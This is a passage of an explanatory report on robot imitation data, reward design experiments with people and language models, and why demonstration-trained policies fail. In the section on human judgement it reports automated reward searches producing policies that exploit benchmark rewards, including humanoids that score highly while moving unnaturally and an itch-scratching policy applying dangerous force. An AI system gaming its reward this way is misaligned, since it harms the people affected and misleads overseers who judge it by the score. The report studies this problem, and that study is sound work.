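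The converted videos still contain no force data. Lee and colleagues say their labels aren't yet accurate enough for tasks that depend on force or fine precision, such as inserting a part into a tight hole. The method also replaces some labour with computing. Converting a 15-second video takes nearly 12 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

Sensor gloves recover some of the missing information. The gloves that Fan and colleagues use record the angles of the finger joints and the pressure on the palm and fingertips. Software then looks for a robot hand position that matches both the fingers' posture and the places where they touched the object. When a real robot replayed the resulting movements with ten objects, it succeeded 84% of the time.

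The gloves measure pressure on a human hand, so the software still has to estimate what the robot's sensors would measure. Using the gloves is also somewhat less simple than filming. Fan and colleagues built special rooms with 14 cameras and scanned every object in advance, and their collection times cover only the demonstrations, not this preparation.

### Generating demonstrations in simulation

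Unlike human video, a simulator records the simulated robot's exact action at every step, but its images and physical contacts may differ from those in a real room. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two sources. Its policy uses human recordings to learn what real scenes look like and simulated ones to learn how the robot moves.

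The human demonstrations are recorded with a camera and a virtual-reality headset on a tripod, and a foot pedal starts and stops the recording. The equipment costs less than $500. People collected demonstrations this way about five times as fast as by teleoperation. Earlier tests of the headset found position errors of about 1.7 centimetres, which could easily make a robot miss a small object. These errors matter less here because the parts of the policy that process human hand movements are discarded before training on the real robot.

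The simulator also generated demonstrations about five times as fast as teleoperation. It produced 500 demonstrations of a task in about three hours on one graphics processor, with no operator. But the policy still needed 80 teleoperated demonstrations of each task to adjust to the real robot.

Strong and colleagues reduce the human labour further. A person performs the task once in front of a camera and scans the objects with a phone, which takes about a minute. Software reconstructs the objects, creates similar ones from photographs and generates 2,000 simulated demonstrations with different objects and starting positions. The whole process takes about two and a half hours, almost all of it computing time.

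Generating 2,000 demonstrations took one minute of human time, while teleoperation took 48 seconds per demonstration. But the generated demonstrations were less useful individually on a task of placing a mug on a coffee machine, where it took about 1,320 of them to match the best policy trained on at most 150 teleoperated ones.

The simulator that worked best also doesn't model contact between the fingers and the object. It moves the object with the gripper, so the demonstrations can't show how much force a grasp needs. Strong and colleagues also tried a simulator that models contact but produces less realistic images. The resulting policy did worse on the mug task, where they think realistic images probably mattered more than realistic contact.

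### Demonstrations for language-model agents

A language-model agent that works on a computer can use the same clicks and keystrokes as a person, so software can record the actions the agent needs directly, without estimating joint movements or forces. The recording does not include the reason for each action. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected demonstrations of about 22,600 computer tasks on three operating systems, then used a language model to write an explanation for each step. These explanations may be plausible but differ from what the person was thinking.

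Demonstrations of professional work can be much more expensive. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. A finished spreadsheet shows what the result should look like but not necessarily the mistakes and checks that led to it, so it is closer to a demonstration of the outcome than of the full sequence of actions.

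*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supplied both the tasks and examples of finished work. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. At $150 an hour, one example would cost $1,050, about 200 times as much as the $5 robot demonstration. The hours and the wage come from different projects, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows how much the price depends on the demonstrator's expertise.

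### Costs missing from the records

Most of these comparisons come from researchers who measured teleoperation against a less laborious method they were proposing. They had less reason to make teleoperation efficient than to improve their own system. Fan and colleagues, for example, mostly work for Paxini, the company that developed the gloves and robot hand in their study. An independent team might get different results with better teleoperation equipment or more experienced operators.

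Engineering time is an even larger gap in the records. Zheng and colleagues didn't log the time they spent preparing and debugging their simulation. Their method took 38 recorded person-hours, compared with 64 for 600 human demonstrations. If the simulation work took more than 26 person-hours, the method saved no labour on this project, though reusing the simulation for other tasks could still produce a saving.

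The records allow a rough estimate of when Lee and colleagues' method would begin to save labour overall. Across four tasks, 400 human videos produced a policy about as successful as one trained on 200 teleoperated demonstrations. Collecting the videos took 1.9 person-hours instead of 5.3, a saving of about 0.85 person-hours per task. But the models that converted the videos had already been trained on 3.8 hours of teleoperated recordings of the same robot. At 14 recorded minutes per person-hour, those recordings would take about 16 person-hours to collect. The method would therefore need about 19 similar tasks to recover that labour, even without counting the time spent developing the software.

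## Experiments in which people and language models write reward functions

Project records rarely include how many versions of a reward function a designer tried, or why the early ones failed. Experimenters can collect this information by giving people a task with a known measure of success and watching them write reward functions for it.

### Thirty people and one small grid

Booth and colleagues asked 30 people who knew reinforcement learning to write reward functions for the grid task from the team's experiments on discount factors. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. The agent is hungry whenever it didn't eat on the previous step. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry.

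Each participant had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings. The reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Participants had to train at least three agents and talk through their reasoning as they worked. They received $40, plus $10 if their final agent was among the ten best. Most were doctoral students, but seven were advanced undergraduates. Having taken a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify as an expert.

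Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. Almost all of them (97%) shaped the reward, even though every available algorithm could learn from the task metric, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy under the task metric. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of participants had submitted a reward that failed in some layouts. The first 12 participants worked on a six-by-six grid, and only four of their rewards passed with food and water in opposite corners. After watching them struggle, the experimenters switched to a four-by-four grid, and ten of the remaining 18 rewards passed.

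Participants were told to design a reward that worked in every layout, but their bonus depended on how well one trained agent performed, not on whether the reward was right for every layout. This may have made them less careful about the harder layouts.

### Why the agent keeps drinking

One participant, P25, submitted this reward:

| Agent's condition | Task metric | P25's reward |
|---|---|---|
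| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 |

P25 rated being neither hungry nor thirsty as the best condition and being both as the worst. Avoiding thirst seemed more important than avoiding hunger. The best policy under this reward is to stand by the water and drink forever, even though each number looks reasonable on its own because the agent has to drink before it can eat.

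Adding up the rewards shows why. In the hardest layout of the small grid, food and water are nine steps apart. Suppose the agent has just drunk and sets off for the food. If it arrives without becoming thirsty, it can eat for about ten steps before thirst forces it to walk back. Ignoring discounting, the totals are:

| Behaviour | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
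| Eat | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9 |
| Whole trip | 28 | | 3.7 |
| Stay at the water and drink | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 |

Even a successful trip therefore earns less than half as much as staying put. Most trips also fail, because the agent has only a 39% (0.9⁹) chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty. If it becomes thirsty, it has to turn back before eating.

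Changing the 0.3 to 0 wouldn't fix this reward. A successful trip would then earn 1 and staying put would earn 0, but each failed trip would lose about 4 points on the way back. The penalty for being hungry and thirsty would have to shrink too.

Another participant, P23, said that giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. P23 still submitted a reward function that gives 0.5 for that condition, −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, and 1 for being neither. When food and water are three steps apart, the agent earns 11.35 for a successful trip and 8 for drinking for the same 16 steps. When they are nine steps apart, it earns 14.05 for a successful trip and 14 for drinking, so the failed trips make staying at the water the better choice. A designer who tested the reward function only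 at the shorter distance would miss this problem.

Booth and colleagues analysed what participants said and found that 83% had designed rewards by rating how good each condition was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that it matters how often the agent visits each condition. The researchers concluded that this was the main cause of the invalid rewards. The learner maximises the sum of its rewards, so a small reward that it can collect at every step may be worth more than a large one that takes many steps to reach.

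### Rewards that work with only one learner

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which here means choosing a reward that works well with one learning algorithm or group of settings but badly with others. They retested participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one algorithm.

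"Much better" meant at least 20,000 more steps without hunger over a million steps of training, a difference of two percentage points. With about four rewards per person and three algorithms, each participant had roughly nine chances to count as overfitting, so the 68% figure is easy to overstate. Some differences were much larger, however. P20 tried a reward with which one algorithm kept the agent fed for about 138,000 steps, then submitted another with which the same algorithm kept it fed for about 1,000.

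The computational experiments support the same conclusion without relying on people's choices. Changing the learning rate, which controls how much the agent adjusts after each experience, reordered the 5,196 rewards almost as much as changing the discount factor. The correlation between rankings at learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 was only 0.11.

The most dramatic individual comparisons exaggerate the effect because the experimenters chose them for being extreme. One participant's reward function produced about 232,000 steps without hunger with one algorithm and only 107 with another. In 30 further runs with each algorithm, the gap was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

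A reward function that trains one agent well may describe the task poorly. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines success and another that designers can adjust to help a particular learner without changing what counts as success.

### Writing a separate reward for each environment

Designers usually need one reward that works in many environments, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one can spoil it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let people write a separate reward for each environment and used software to combine the rewards.

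The software treats each reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers usually, but not always, choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they are considering. It models the probability of choosing a particular reward as proportional to e^(βR), where R is the true value of the behaviour the reward produces and β measures how reliable the designer is.

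Suppose a robot can take a long route around a vase or a short route close to it. There are two equally likely theories about the designer. If the designer cares about the vase, the long route is worth 2 and the short one 0. If the designer cares only about speed, the long route is worth −1 and the short one 0. The designer writes a reward that makes the robot take the long route. With β = 1 and one possible reward for each route, the probability of this choice is

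e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88

under the first theory and 0.27 under the second. The probability that the designer cares about the vase therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 0.77. A second room with the same numbers would raise it to 0.91. In a new room, the robot plans with the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities.

Ratner and colleagues compared writing a separate reward for each environment with writing one reward for all of them. Thirty online participants adjusted rewards for five grid worlds, and 60 adjusted them for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Each participant used both methods. Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average, and the robot's losses in new environments, compared with the best possible behaviour, were 70% smaller. In the grid-world study, the average rating for ease of use was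 5.49 for separate rewards and 2.35 for a single reward.

Part of the improvement could have come from the statistical inference instead of the separate rewards. To check, the experimenters applied the same kind of inference to the single rewards. This helped, but separate rewards still did significantly better.

Three further studies, with 80 participants each, showed that the advantage depends on how the task is divided among environments. It was clearest when each grid world contained three or four of the five types of terrain. The methods did about equally well when every grid world contained all five types or only two. The time saving was statistically significant with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

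Ratner and colleagues' method might not have helped Booth and colleagues' participants, because all four combinations of hunger and thirst can occur in every layout. Ratner and colleagues showed their participants the path the robot should take, so the times they measured include adjusting the reward but not deciding what the robot should do.

### Scoring a reward before training

A designer can also test a reward by checking whether it ranks recorded behaviour the way a person would. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this check into a number called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It runs from −1, when the reward reverses every one of the person's preferences, to 1, when it matches them all. If there are no ties, it is

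(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

In their driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A driver who crashes on 10% of trips has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, though most people would prefer the parked car. The three outcomes and this driver form six pairs. The reward orders five of them as most people would, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

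Calculating the coefficient doesn't require training an agent, but someone has to supply the preferences. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient as long as the trajectories in each pair start from the same situation or mix of situations.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the hunger and thirst task. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from a domain expert, and repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards. They chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a diagram of the rankings.

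The coefficient alone cut the average time by about half, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The times also leave out the work of ranking the trajectories, which nobody had to do in this experiment because the "expert" ranking came from the task metric.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners a harder job. They had to set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft on a pad. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better of two clips 148 times. Participants saw 15 of these pairs, together with the returns their current weights gave to both clips. Six of them also saw the coefficient. The experimenters then trained agents on the final rewards:

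| | Share of landings on the pad, by participant | Average | Average number of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the coefficient | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 99% | 20% | 50 |
| With the coefficient | 0%, 17%, 60%, 99%, 100%, 100% | 63% | 44 |

The difference in landings was barely statistically significant, and all of the first group's landings came from one person. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload. But they made nearly as many adjustments as the others, so seeing the coefficient seems to have made the work easier and more successful, but not much shorter.

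A high coefficient didn't guarantee a useful reward. Two participants ended with coefficients of 0.61 and 0.62, but agents trained on one reward never landed on the pad, while agents trained on the other always did. A third participant reached 0.73 with a reward that gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. Agents trained on it landed on the pad only 17% of the time, probably because it gave them so little guidance.

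The researchers also had a program fit the weights directly to the expert's 148 choices between clips. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained on rewards from participants who had the coefficient, and the method avoided dozens of manual adjustments. The simulator's original hand-written reward did better than both, with a success rate of 100%.

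*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also combines written objectives with human comparisons. Designers first identify the outcomes they care about. An algorithm then selects a few measurements that cover those outcomes, and preference questions narrow the weights. Starting with outcomes should discourage designers from rewarding intermediate behaviour such as drinking.

### How language models write rewards

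A language model can take over much of the trial and error. Most systems repeat four steps:

1. **Propose.** The model reads a description of the task and information about the simulator, often its source code, and writes several reward functions.
2. **Train.** A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each reward.
3. **Evaluate.** A program, a person or another model scores the policies.
4. **Revise.** The language model receives the best reward with a report on how training went, and writes new versions.

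*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), an influential early system, used GPT-4 to write reward functions. It generated 16 rewards in each of five rounds and ran the whole search five times, for 400 candidates per task. The feedback to GPT-4 showed how each part of the reward had changed during training, because a single score for the policy doesn't show which part needs work.

On 24 of 29 simulated tasks (83%), Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human-written ones that came with the tasks. The paper's abstract reports all 24 as wins. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen through training in stages with Eureka's rewards.

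This experiment compared a large search with a single existing reward. Eureka tested its candidates on the same metric used for the final comparison, and no human designer was given 400 attempts. But the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, which probably put Eureka at a disadvantage. *RDA* (2026), which describes a later system, also uses the rewards supplied with two benchmarks to represent expert human engineering.

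Like the human participants, language models can shape rewards badly. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* found two common problems in rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for small grid puzzles. Some gave so many intermediate bonuses that the agent could collect them without finishing the task, and in others the model had misinterpreted the information available from the simulator. On a lava-avoidance puzzle, agents succeeded 64% of the time without shaping and 38% with the model's first attempt at it, though results varied widely between runs.

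Revision may help less than it first appeared to. On a puzzle where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, the success rate was 2% without shaping and 98% after the model had revised its reward using feedback from short training runs. But the model also received advice about common mistakes when it revised. When a later test gave the same advice before the first attempt, the benefit of revision varied across two puzzles and three language models, and none of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Making four attempts within the same training budget was also competitive with revision.

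### Comparing automated methods

Published results are hard to compare because systems use different language models, learning algorithms and tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces a benchmark called BIRD that runs them under common conditions. The paper compared six published methods, including Eureka and RDA, on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight rewards each.

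The rewards varied in quality even within a round. In one search for a reward to teach a robot to press a button, the policy trained with the best of the first eight candidates succeeded 89% of the time, while the policy trained with the worst never succeeded.

The methods performed similarly. REvolve, which keeps several groups of reward functions and combines the better ones, did best overall, but none of the others was consistently ahead of the rest. CARD used about a tenth as much training and did worse, but by less than that difference would suggest.

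The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- Judge each reward by the saved policy that earned the highest return under it, instead of the policy at the end of training.
- Give the language model a summary of the feedback.
- Use success at the task to rank the rewards.
- Let the model see the previous four turns of its work.

Most of the other choices, including tips on reward engineering and larger populations of candidates, had small or uncertain effects. The researchers also tried 24 combinations of design choices on four tasks. Two new methods from this search ranked first and second, both across all 21 tasks and with those four excluded.

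Later rounds brought smaller improvements. The researchers attribute this to the model mostly adjusting a reward's weights instead of changing its structure. Over five rounds, the rewards from four of the methods generally came no closer to those supplied with the benchmarks. Closeness to the benchmark rewards also didn't predict how well a policy did, so quite different rewards can evidently train similarly successful policies.

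The cost of language-model calls was modest. The roughly 1,500 searches used about 2.2 billion tokens, or 1.5 million each. At $15 per million tokens, each search would cost about $22. Training took longer on the hardest tasks. A search for a humanoid task averaged about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

These methods depend heavily on simulation. Training a policy usually took a million steps, so a real robot carrying out ten commands a second would need more than 1,100 hours to train 40 policies, even if nobody had to reset it. Someone therefore has to build a simulator that resembles the real task closely enough.

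### The work that remains for people

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* accepts that machine-written rewards typically do much better than human-written ones. But most of the methods it compares still need a person to define success. On three of its four groups of tasks, they rank candidate rewards using the benchmark's human-written reward, which the language model never sees.

RDA avoids this by having a model that can interpret images judge the trained policies. Whether it can do so reliably depends on whether the images show what matters. To find out how well benchmark scores matched human judgement, two of the researchers rated 257 clips for how fully the agent completed its task. For most clips, they also rated how natural the behaviour looked. This table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

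| Tasks | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple manipulation, such as opening a drawer | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Simple simulated bodies, such as a hopping leg | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistive care, such as feeding a patient | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Humanoid walking and crawling | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two weak correlations have different explanations. On the care tasks, people gave higher ratings than the benchmark did because they could see the arm reach the patient but often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right place. On the humanoid tasks, they gave lower ratings because the benchmark rewarded upright, forward-moving behaviour that they didn't consider walking or crawling. Better measurements would help with the care tasks, but the humanoid tasks need to be better defined.

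Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's target reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple programs that the researchers wrote to hop backwards or rock in place earned comparable rewards. So the problem was the human-written reward, which is the kind *RDA* uses to represent expert engineering. An automated search can find more effective ways to exploit such a reward without revealing that anything is wrong.

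Some of the resulting behaviour would be dangerous outside a simulator. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward. But at one point it pressed the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which might not be obvious from a video.

Only two people gave these ratings. Both helped write the paper and knew the study's purpose, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. On clips they both rated, their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. The estimates for the harder tasks are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the care tasks runs from 0 to 0.76, and there were only two humanoid tasks. But the finding that the humanoids moved unnaturally doesn't depend on fine distinctions, since 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible score.

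Replacing the human raters with a model doesn't yet solve the problem. On high-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's judgements differed from the benchmark score by an average of 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. The model was therefore least reliable at distinguishing good policies from very good ones, which matters most in the later rounds of a search. It also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers discovered only when people looked at the clips.

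Automation therefore moves much of the human work from writing reward code to judging behaviour. This may still save time, since writing 20 versions by hand took five hours in the earlier example, while watching a three-minute clip of each of 40 policies would take two hours. But the viewer must know what to look for. For a task like scratching an itch, someone must also measure the force and decide how much is acceptable.

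*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) proposes an experiment to compare the hours people spend designing rewards with the number of calls to a language model. It predicts that language models will cut design time by a factor of ten. To test whether they reduce total work, the experiment would also have to count the hours people spend checking the trained policies.

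## Experiments on where learning from demonstrations breaks down

Behaviour cloning uses no reward function, so a robot trained this way can't exploit a badly written one, but it can still drop a cup, stall halfway through the task or never move. Experiments have linked these failures to features of the task and the recorded demonstrations, but many robot experiments use too few trials to distinguish a real effect from chance.

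Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how much the number of trials matters when evaluating policies. The task was to put a green felt ball in a basket within 30 seconds, ignoring two red balls. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on the same demonstrations and scored 1,340 attempts on a low-cost robot arm. When the same trained policy was tested twice on the same ten arrangements of balls, the number of successes differed by two on average. So a policy that succeeds seven times out of ten may be no better than one that succeeds five times. Even with 40 attempts, the success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

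Scoring errors were a smaller problem. Cowling's score sheet disagreed with the robot's own recordings in 2% of attempts. The Toyota Research Institute found a similar rate when other people rechecked about a quarter of the real-robot trials for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behavior model is a policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The team ran 50 trials per policy on each real task, and the evaluators didn't know which policy they were watching.

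### New rooms and new objects

A robot trained on a hundred demonstrations in one kitchen may still fail in another. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether more demonstrations or more varied ones would help with two tasks, pouring water into a mug and placing a computer mouse on a mouse pad. People with handheld grippers recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, using a different bottle or mouse in each. Lin and colleagues trained policies on subsets of these recordings and tested each policy 80 times, in eight new places with two new objects in each.

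Adding places kept improving performance, but extra demonstrations in the same place stopped helping after about 50. Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations from 8 places, 800 from 16 and 1,600 from 32. The experimenters then recorded 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places for two more tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected this data in one afternoon. Average success in new places ranged from 85% to 92.5% across all four tasks.

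Near-perfect performance would require far more demonstrations. The shortfall from a perfect score shrinks roughly as a power of the number of places. On the mouse task, 32 places gave an average score of about 0.93 out of 1, and the fitted curve predicts that 0.99 would take 1,191 places, or almost 60,000 demonstrations at 50 per place. The curve rests on only six points, and Lin and colleagues didn't test the prediction.

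Strong and colleagues found a similar effect with the number of demonstrations held constant. They trained policies on 150 teleoperated demonstrations of placing a mug on a coffee machine, then tested them on seven mugs and seven machines. When all the demonstrations used one mug and one machine, the policy succeeded in at most 12% of trials. When the demonstrations used four of each, it succeeded in 62%. Each policy had 50 trials, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Even 2,000 computer-generated demonstrations with a single mug and machine produced about 38% success.

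### Demonstrations of recovery

Few demonstrations show how to recover from a mistake, although the noise that Zhang and colleagues recommend adds some small recoveries. Zheng and colleagues obtained other examples of recovery by having an AI agent correct the robot's mistakes.

They tested how adding 1,200 of these trajectories to 300 human demonstrations affected two vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on models that process images and text. One was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and the other was Nvidia's GR00T. Both had learned from data on many other tasks before this training. The second number in each cell is for unfamiliar object positions, lighting or backgrounds:

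| Training data | π0.5 success | GR00T success |
|---|---|---|
| 300 human demonstrations | 33% / 15% | 9% / 4% |
| 600 human demonstrations | 68% / 47% | 24% / 12% |
| 300 human, 1,200 from an earlier recovery method | 64% / 48% | 49% / 32% |
| 300 human, 1,200 from the new method | 83% / 67% | 58% / 38% |

The new method did better than doubling the number of human demonstrations, only partly because it produced more data. With π0.5, the same number of trajectories from the earlier method did no better than 600 human demonstrations, so the content of the extra trajectories evidently matters as well as their number.

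The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of recovery behaviour, because the added trajectories also include ordinary successful behaviour. Averaged over the two models, the agent still had to take over from the robot in 33% of attempts, down from 58%.

### Longer tasks

Even a good policy can look poor on a long task. If a robot completes each part of a task 90% of the time, and one failure ends the run, it will complete a five-part task only 59% of the time.

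*Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026) reports 80 runs on four real tasks, including preparing breakfast and putting objects in a bin. The tasks had three to five parts each, with an average of 3.75. The robot completed an average of 2.75 consecutive parts, compared with 2.20 when its policy had less information about where and when to act. On the five-part bin task, the policy with more information completed an average of 3.55 parts.

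In the simulations of *RoboLab* (2026), π0.5 succeeded on 13.5% of attempts at complex tasks. It reached about a third of the milestones in its failed attempts, so the success rate alone understates how much it could do.

The success rate was about 20% on tasks with seven parts but zero on slightly shorter or longer tasks, so it didn't fall steadily with length. Most of the seven-part attempts involved putting simple cubes and blocks into a bin, where each object needs much the same movements as the last. The researchers therefore warn against reading their results as a measure of how length affects difficulty. Misplacing one cube also has little effect on placing the next, so these tasks are short by Bagnell's measure of the horizon.

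Policies fail at some long tasks because they can't remember what they have done. *WorldToken* (2026) tested this on a task of putting blocks in order by swapping them. The policy succeeded in 28% of attempts when it could use the last 32 time steps, and in 95% when it could use the last 608. All 24 attempts that needed only one swap succeeded whatever the length of the history, so the longer history helped only when the policy had to keep track of several swaps. In a separate test that let the policy continue after its first success, one run reached 31 correctly ordered swaps in 14 minutes.

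Most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in moving the blocks rather than from choosing the wrong order. The robot might put a block down in the wrong place and then stall without correcting it. With a longer history, the policy can infer which swap comes next, but it still lacks examples of how to fix a misplaced block.

### Precise movements and force

Many failures happen in the last centimetre. Cowling used recordings from a gripper camera to find where each attempt went wrong. One of the four policies, ACT, is a fairly small network that starts with no robot experience. With more demonstrations, it learned first to reach the ball and then to hold on to it. After 12 demonstrations, it closed its gripper without the ball between the jaws in 47 of 60 attempts. After 50, it reached the ball in 47 of 60 but lost its grip in 15. After 100, it reached the ball in 59 and usually delivered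 it.

An electrical connector has to line up with its socket and may break if the robot pushes too hard. In *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly*, Kernbach, Bargmann and colleagues (2026) trained policies on up to 300 demonstrations of inserting connectors. The policies received images from a fixed camera and readings from a force sensor, and set how hard the robot pushed and twisted in each direction rather than its position. They succeeded in more than 90% of attempts across five types of automotive connector, with starting positions that varied by up to 20 millimetres, whereas rule-based search methods typically handle errors of about 2 millimetres.

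These are good results for behaviour cloning on a task that depends on touch, but the conditions were favourable. The robot was already holding the connector, and the lighting and camera stayed fixed. An attempt could count as a success before the connector made electrical contact. The robot only had to push the car-door connector 80% of the way in, because its fingers would hit the door if it pushed further.

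Success can vary greatly between similar-looking insertion tasks. Kernbach and colleagues cite a vision-language-action model that inserted electrical plugs 80% of the time but USB connectors only 25%.

Many researchers use reinforcement learning for the tightest fits. *From Reach to Insert* (2026), which concerns gaps of about 0.05 millimetres, attributes this to errors that compound during contact, because policies trained by imitation alone often can't recover from them. *InsertAnything* (2026) trained policies entirely in simulation, using feedback from fingertip force sensors and a reward for alignment and insertion. On real robots, the policies handled gaps as small as 0.02 millimetres without any real demonstrations. One policy succeeded in 95% of attempts across eight real tasks that were not in its training.

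The connector and simulation experiments used different parts, so their success rates don't show which method is better, only that one can succeed without the other failing. An engineer who can simulate the contact accurately and write the reward may not need demonstrations, and one who can record force may not need the simulation.

### Habits and side effects in the recordings

Every demonstration in Cowling's study began with a pause, typically of 2.8 seconds, before the operator moved. Diffusion Policy, one of the four policies, produces actions by repeatedly refining random numbers. Because of the pauses, it failed to start moving in 106 of 110 attempts. The usual action at the starting position in the recordings was to stay still, and a robot that stays still sees almost the same image at the next step, so it stays still again.

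Cowling cut the pause from every recording and retrained the policy. The arm then failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts. To check that nothing else had changed, Cowling also retrained a policy on the original recordings and tested it alongside the new ones. With that policy, the arm failed to start in nine of ten attempts.

The pause didn't affect every policy the same way. ACT and π0.5 always started, even though they were trained on the uncut recordings. SmolVLA, a small pretrained policy, failed to start in 94 of 200 attempts. Two other versions of Diffusion Policy trained on the uncut recordings usually started, so the pause makes freezing likely but not certain.

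Freezing can also make more data look harmful. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 53% with 50 demonstrations to 38% with 200 because the policy froze more often. Among attempts in which the arm moved, the success rate rose from 66% to 71%, so the policy had not become worse at handling the ball.

A robot can freeze even after large-scale training. The Toyota team trained a policy on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, then on demonstrations of turning a cup upside down. In 89 of 200 simulated attempts at this task, the robot never left its starting position.

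A policy can also learn to respond to a side effect of the demonstrator's action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a policy may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians. When this policy drives the car, the light comes on only if the policy brakes, so nothing triggers the braking. Covering the light would improve the policy, even though the policy would then have less information.

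De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the information that policies received in several simulated tasks. The policies could then predict the demonstrator's next action well but performed worse when they acted for themselves. The researchers found that asking the demonstrator a limited number of questions, or some practice with reward, could identify which information to ignore.

A long history gives a policy more opportunities to make this mistake, because it can often predict the next action by continuing the previous ones. Partly for this reason, many successful robot policies use only a few recent observations. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that lengthening the history often did not cause severe failure, especially with a suitable network design. More training data substantially reduced the problem, although harder movements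 needed more data. This is indirect evidence that causal confusion has become easier to avoid, because the experiments tested long histories in general, which can also cause other problems.

### Novices and conflicting methods

Demonstrators differ in skill as well as habits. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues compared policies trained on 200 demonstrations by a single skilled operator with policies trained on 300 by six operators of varying skill. On the harder tasks, policies generally did worse with the larger, mixed set. Policies with some memory handled the mixed set better, perhaps because recent actions indicated which operator's method they were following.

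Even demonstrations from skilled operators can produce a policy that fails if the operators use different methods. Suppose a kettle stands between the robot and a cup, and half of the demonstrations go round it to the left and half to the right. A policy trained to minimise its average squared error will predict the average of the two movements, which goes straight into the kettle.

Newer policies avoid much of this problem by representing several possible actions instead of their average. Because Diffusion Policy starts from different random numbers each time, it may go left on one attempt and right on another. Predicting a sequence of actions also makes the robot less likely to switch between them halfway. These policies can learn from demonstrators who use different good methods, but they can also copy bad ones. If a third of the demonstrators hold the cup by its rim and sometimes drop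 it, the policy may reproduce their grip.

### Hands that people control badly

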